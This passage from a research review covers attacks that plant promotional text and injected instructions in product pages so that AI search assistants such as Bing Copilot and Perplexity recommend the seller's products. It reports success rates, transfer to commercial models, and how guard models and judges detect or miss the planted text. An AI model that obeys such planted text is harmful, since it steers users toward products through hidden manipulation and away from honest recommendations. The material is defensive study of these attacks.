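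Neither experiment tested whether Perplexity would have found the altered page, since the researchers supplied the address both times.

### Bing Copilot, and several sellers at once

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, measured success rates on live services. They filled 50 pages of their own website with invented cameras, books and news, added simple injections to some of the pages, and asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations.

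Bing Copilot recommended an invented camera in 34.0% of answers without an injection and 59.4% with one. The rate for real cameras from Nikon or Fujifilm stayed at 57.9%. An answer can recommend several products, so here the injection added a recommendation without displacing the famous brand. When all the cameras were invented, the injection displaced a rival. Bing had always recommended both of the two similar cameras, but once one camera's page contained an injection, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as the other.

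The invented pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find them, so the researchers named their website in the question, which they acknowledge real shoppers wouldn't do. A smaller test avoided this problem by using their research group's website and its page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which both appeared in the top five results for the group's name. The researchers added a footnote to the GitHub page presenting it as the only reliable source on their work, then asked about the group without mentioning GitHub. Bing Copilot and Perplexity often left the main website out of their citations, although it was the top result in an ordinary search. This shows that an injection can work on a page that a service finds for itself, but a search for a research group's name has far less competition than a search for a good camera.

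An injection on one page can also promote something on another. Nestaas and colleagues put an injection on one page to promote an invented newspaper that the page didn't belong to. On Bing this worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% when a page promoted itself. But in 80% of the successes, the answer didn't mention the page with the injection, so someone who checked only the recommended product's page would not find the injection.

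The researchers reported their findings to the affected companies in March 2024. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and added protections, so the Bing figures come from a version of the service that no longer exists.

They also tested what happens when competitors copy the attack, by adding injections to four rival listings one after another. They conclude that a seller who holds back does better by joining in, but that all four end up with fewer recommendations than if nobody had attacked, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When Perplexity was running Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, it often refused to recommend anything if there were several injections.

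The Berkeley experiments couldn't have shown this, because they altered one page at a time and every answer had to list all eight products.

### Whether the search step still finds the page

Pfrommer and colleagues offer some evidence for their assumption that a query that finds the original page will also find the altered one. Many retrievers use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and select the pages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

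similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers added the texts developed against GPT-3.5 Turbo to their pages and compared the embedding of each altered page with that of its original. The median similarity was 0.93, against 0.47 for pairs of different, unaltered pages. Almost all the altered pages scored at least 0.8 against their originals, while 99% of the pairs of different pages scored below about 0.71.

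The altered pages stay on the same subject, but a retriever compares pages with the query. If an original page has a similarity of 0.70 to a query, an altered page with a similarity of 0.93 to the original could in principle score anywhere from 0.39 to 0.91 against that query. Such extremes are unlikely, but a small drop is enough to keep a page from being retrieved when many similar products compete for a few places.

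The figure of 0.47 is also a weak comparison. With 400 pages in 50 categories, fewer than 2% of possible pairs come from the same category, so most pairs match something like a shampoo with a lawn mower, whereas a shampoo page competes with other shampoo pages for a place in the results. Each page in this test also contained one copy of the planted text, while the pages that Sonar read contained 15.

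After their study of search passages, Yin, Wang and colleagues tested a full search pipeline on Amazon product listings in *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026). For each shopping query, a retriever selected ten products and a reranker, a second model that judges the candidates more closely, put them in order. The answering model received the top five and recommended three. The researchers ran 200 queries with a retriever that matches words and 200 with one that uses embeddings.

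They altered the listing that the reranker had originally placed tenth, so without the change the answering model would never have seen it. In one condition they put the altered listing among the ten candidates themselves, as earlier studies had done. In the other they added it to the product database and let the retriever decide. These are the averages for the two retrievers:

| Method | Retriever still selects the listing | Recommended, retrieval guaranteed | Recommended, full pipeline |
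| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search | 88% | 57% | 40% |
| Fixed command to the model | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| Imitation of a shopper's reasoning | 95% | 50% | 54% |
| Imitation of a customer review | 92% | 55% | 47% |
| Token-by-token optimisation (three methods) | 75% | 2% | 1% |

The tree search succeeded nearly a third less often in the full pipeline. Retrieval removed about 12 of every 100 altered listings, and the reranker left about 45 more outside the top five. The answering model, which had to choose three of five products, recommended about 40 of the remaining 43 listings. Random choice would have included about 60% of those listings.

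The fixed command lost the most effectiveness, because the same block of text on every listing dilutes the words that match the query. The imitated reasoning did slightly better in the full pipeline than with guaranteed retrieval, because its text repeats the user's query and retrievers rank it higher as a result. Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overstated the threat. This is fair for the fixed command, but the tree search's 40% rate is still high for products that would otherwise have had no chance.

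Both the reranker and the answering model were Qwen3-8B, a small model that the researchers chose partly because it is easy to manipulate. The listings also lacked ratings and sales figures, which are hard for a seller to fake and which a real shop could use to filter out poor products. The 40% figure could therefore be too high for a commercial service, but it could also be too low for a determined attacker, because the tree search didn't reward texts for helping with retrieval.

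*GEO-Bench* also tests a reranker that scores each product against the query separately and doesn't write text. The tree-search texts had a mean normalised gain of 0.13 on it, compared with 0.18 on the language model they were developed against. Those texts read as ordinary sales copy, though, so the result may not apply to the commands in the Berkeley texts.

### Transfer to later models

The two imitation methods in the table come from Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, who compared them with the tree search on four commercial models. They took lists of ten products from Amazon's search results and tried to promote the last one. The tree search developed its texts on Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers then used those texts on the other models:

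| Model | First place | Top three | Top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | 47.5% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 39.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude 4 | 34.5% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| Grok-3 | 29.5% | 40.5% | 50.0% |

Without planted text, the last product never reached the top five on any model because, as Jin and colleagues explain, the models mostly kept Amazon's order. The planted text therefore overcame a strong position effect in about a third of cases, even though it was written partly with a much smaller model from another company.

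The comparison covers only home and kitchen products, and the models received the product text directly, so it doesn't test retrieval. The two imitation methods put the product first in 77% to 84% of cases, but unlike the tree search, they could use the tested model's own rankings to revise their texts.

*GEO-Bench* also shows that texts transfer better to some models than to others. Texts developed on Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.18 on that model, 0.19 on Mistral 7B and 0.16 on Qwen2.5 14B, but only 0.10 on GPT-4o-mini.

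The four commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, and their results don't reliably predict how newer models behave. In Paeng's tests, a planted instruction helped a product when the model was one of three GPT-5 models and hurt it when the model was Claude Opus 4.6, so even the direction of the effect can differ between companies' models.

### Detecting the planted text

Pfrommer and colleagues did not test any defences. One common defence is a guard, a smaller model that screens text before the main model reads it. Yin and colleagues tried three off-the-shelf guards and scored them with the F1 measure:

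F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged listings that had been altered, and recall is the share of altered listings that the guard flagged. On the tree-search texts, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 scored 0%, its Llama Guard 4 scored 20% and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 42%. Prompt Guard 2 scored 96% on the fixed command because that text contains obvious markers of an injection.

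The researchers then trained Prompt Guard 2 further on altered and clean listings from 104 queries. Its score on the tree-search texts rose to 95% when the test had equal numbers of altered and clean listings. With nine clean listings for every altered one, a ratio closer to what a service would handle, the score was 79%, and about 29% of the flagged listings were clean.

By these figures, the guard caught roughly 89 of every 100 altered listings and wrongly flagged about 37 of 900 clean ones, or 4%. If only one page in a thousand contained planted text, the guard would wrongly flag about 45 clean pages for each altered page it caught. Yin and colleagues call these attacks easy to detect, but they split their data by query rather than by attack method, so the test doesn't show how well the guard would detect a new style of planted text.

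*GEO-Bench* used a general language model as the judge, with a threshold at which it flagged 6% of unaltered descriptions. It flagged 60% of the tree-search texts written by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 22% of those written by Qwen2.5 14B. The two sets promoted products equally well before filtering, but afterwards the Llama texts kept 0.07 of their 0.18 gain and the Qwen texts kept 0.14. The judge was also Qwen2.5 14B, so it may have been less likely to flag writing in its own style, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

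Other filters helped only a little. The planted sales copy was more predictable than the original descriptions, so a filter for strange wording would miss it. Adding a list of promotional phrases to the judge reduced the Qwen texts' remaining gain to 0.08, but the two filters together flagged 10% of unaltered descriptions. A threshold that flagged 5% of clean descriptions in four of the datasets flagged 43% in the fifth, so a threshold that works for one catalogue can fail on another. No attacker in the benchmark tried to evade the judge, so real detection rates could be lower.

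People may not be much better at spotting manipulation in well-written text. Jin and colleagues asked 20 people whether product descriptions looked manipulated. Participants said yes for 18% of the descriptions with an imitated review and 12% of the descriptions with no added text.

A service can also reduce the effect without deciding which pages are dishonest. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, trained a reranker to place rewritten pages below their originals and gave the answering model written advice on choosing sources. Across seven rewriting methods and five models, average attack success fell from 50% to 6%, while the models kept 94% of their use of legitimate evidence. The attacks were persuasive rewrites without commands, so it is uncertain how well the defence would work against the Berkeley texts.

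### What sellers are doing

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a commercial network that publishes promotional articles for paying clients on three Chinese content platforms. This method differs from planting commands on a product page. Across nine AI services, 4.5% to 20% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve came from this network, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it. Eight of the services named the network's clients in 52% of answers and leading brands in the same categories in 68%, but these figures don't show how often the services would have named the clients without the articles.
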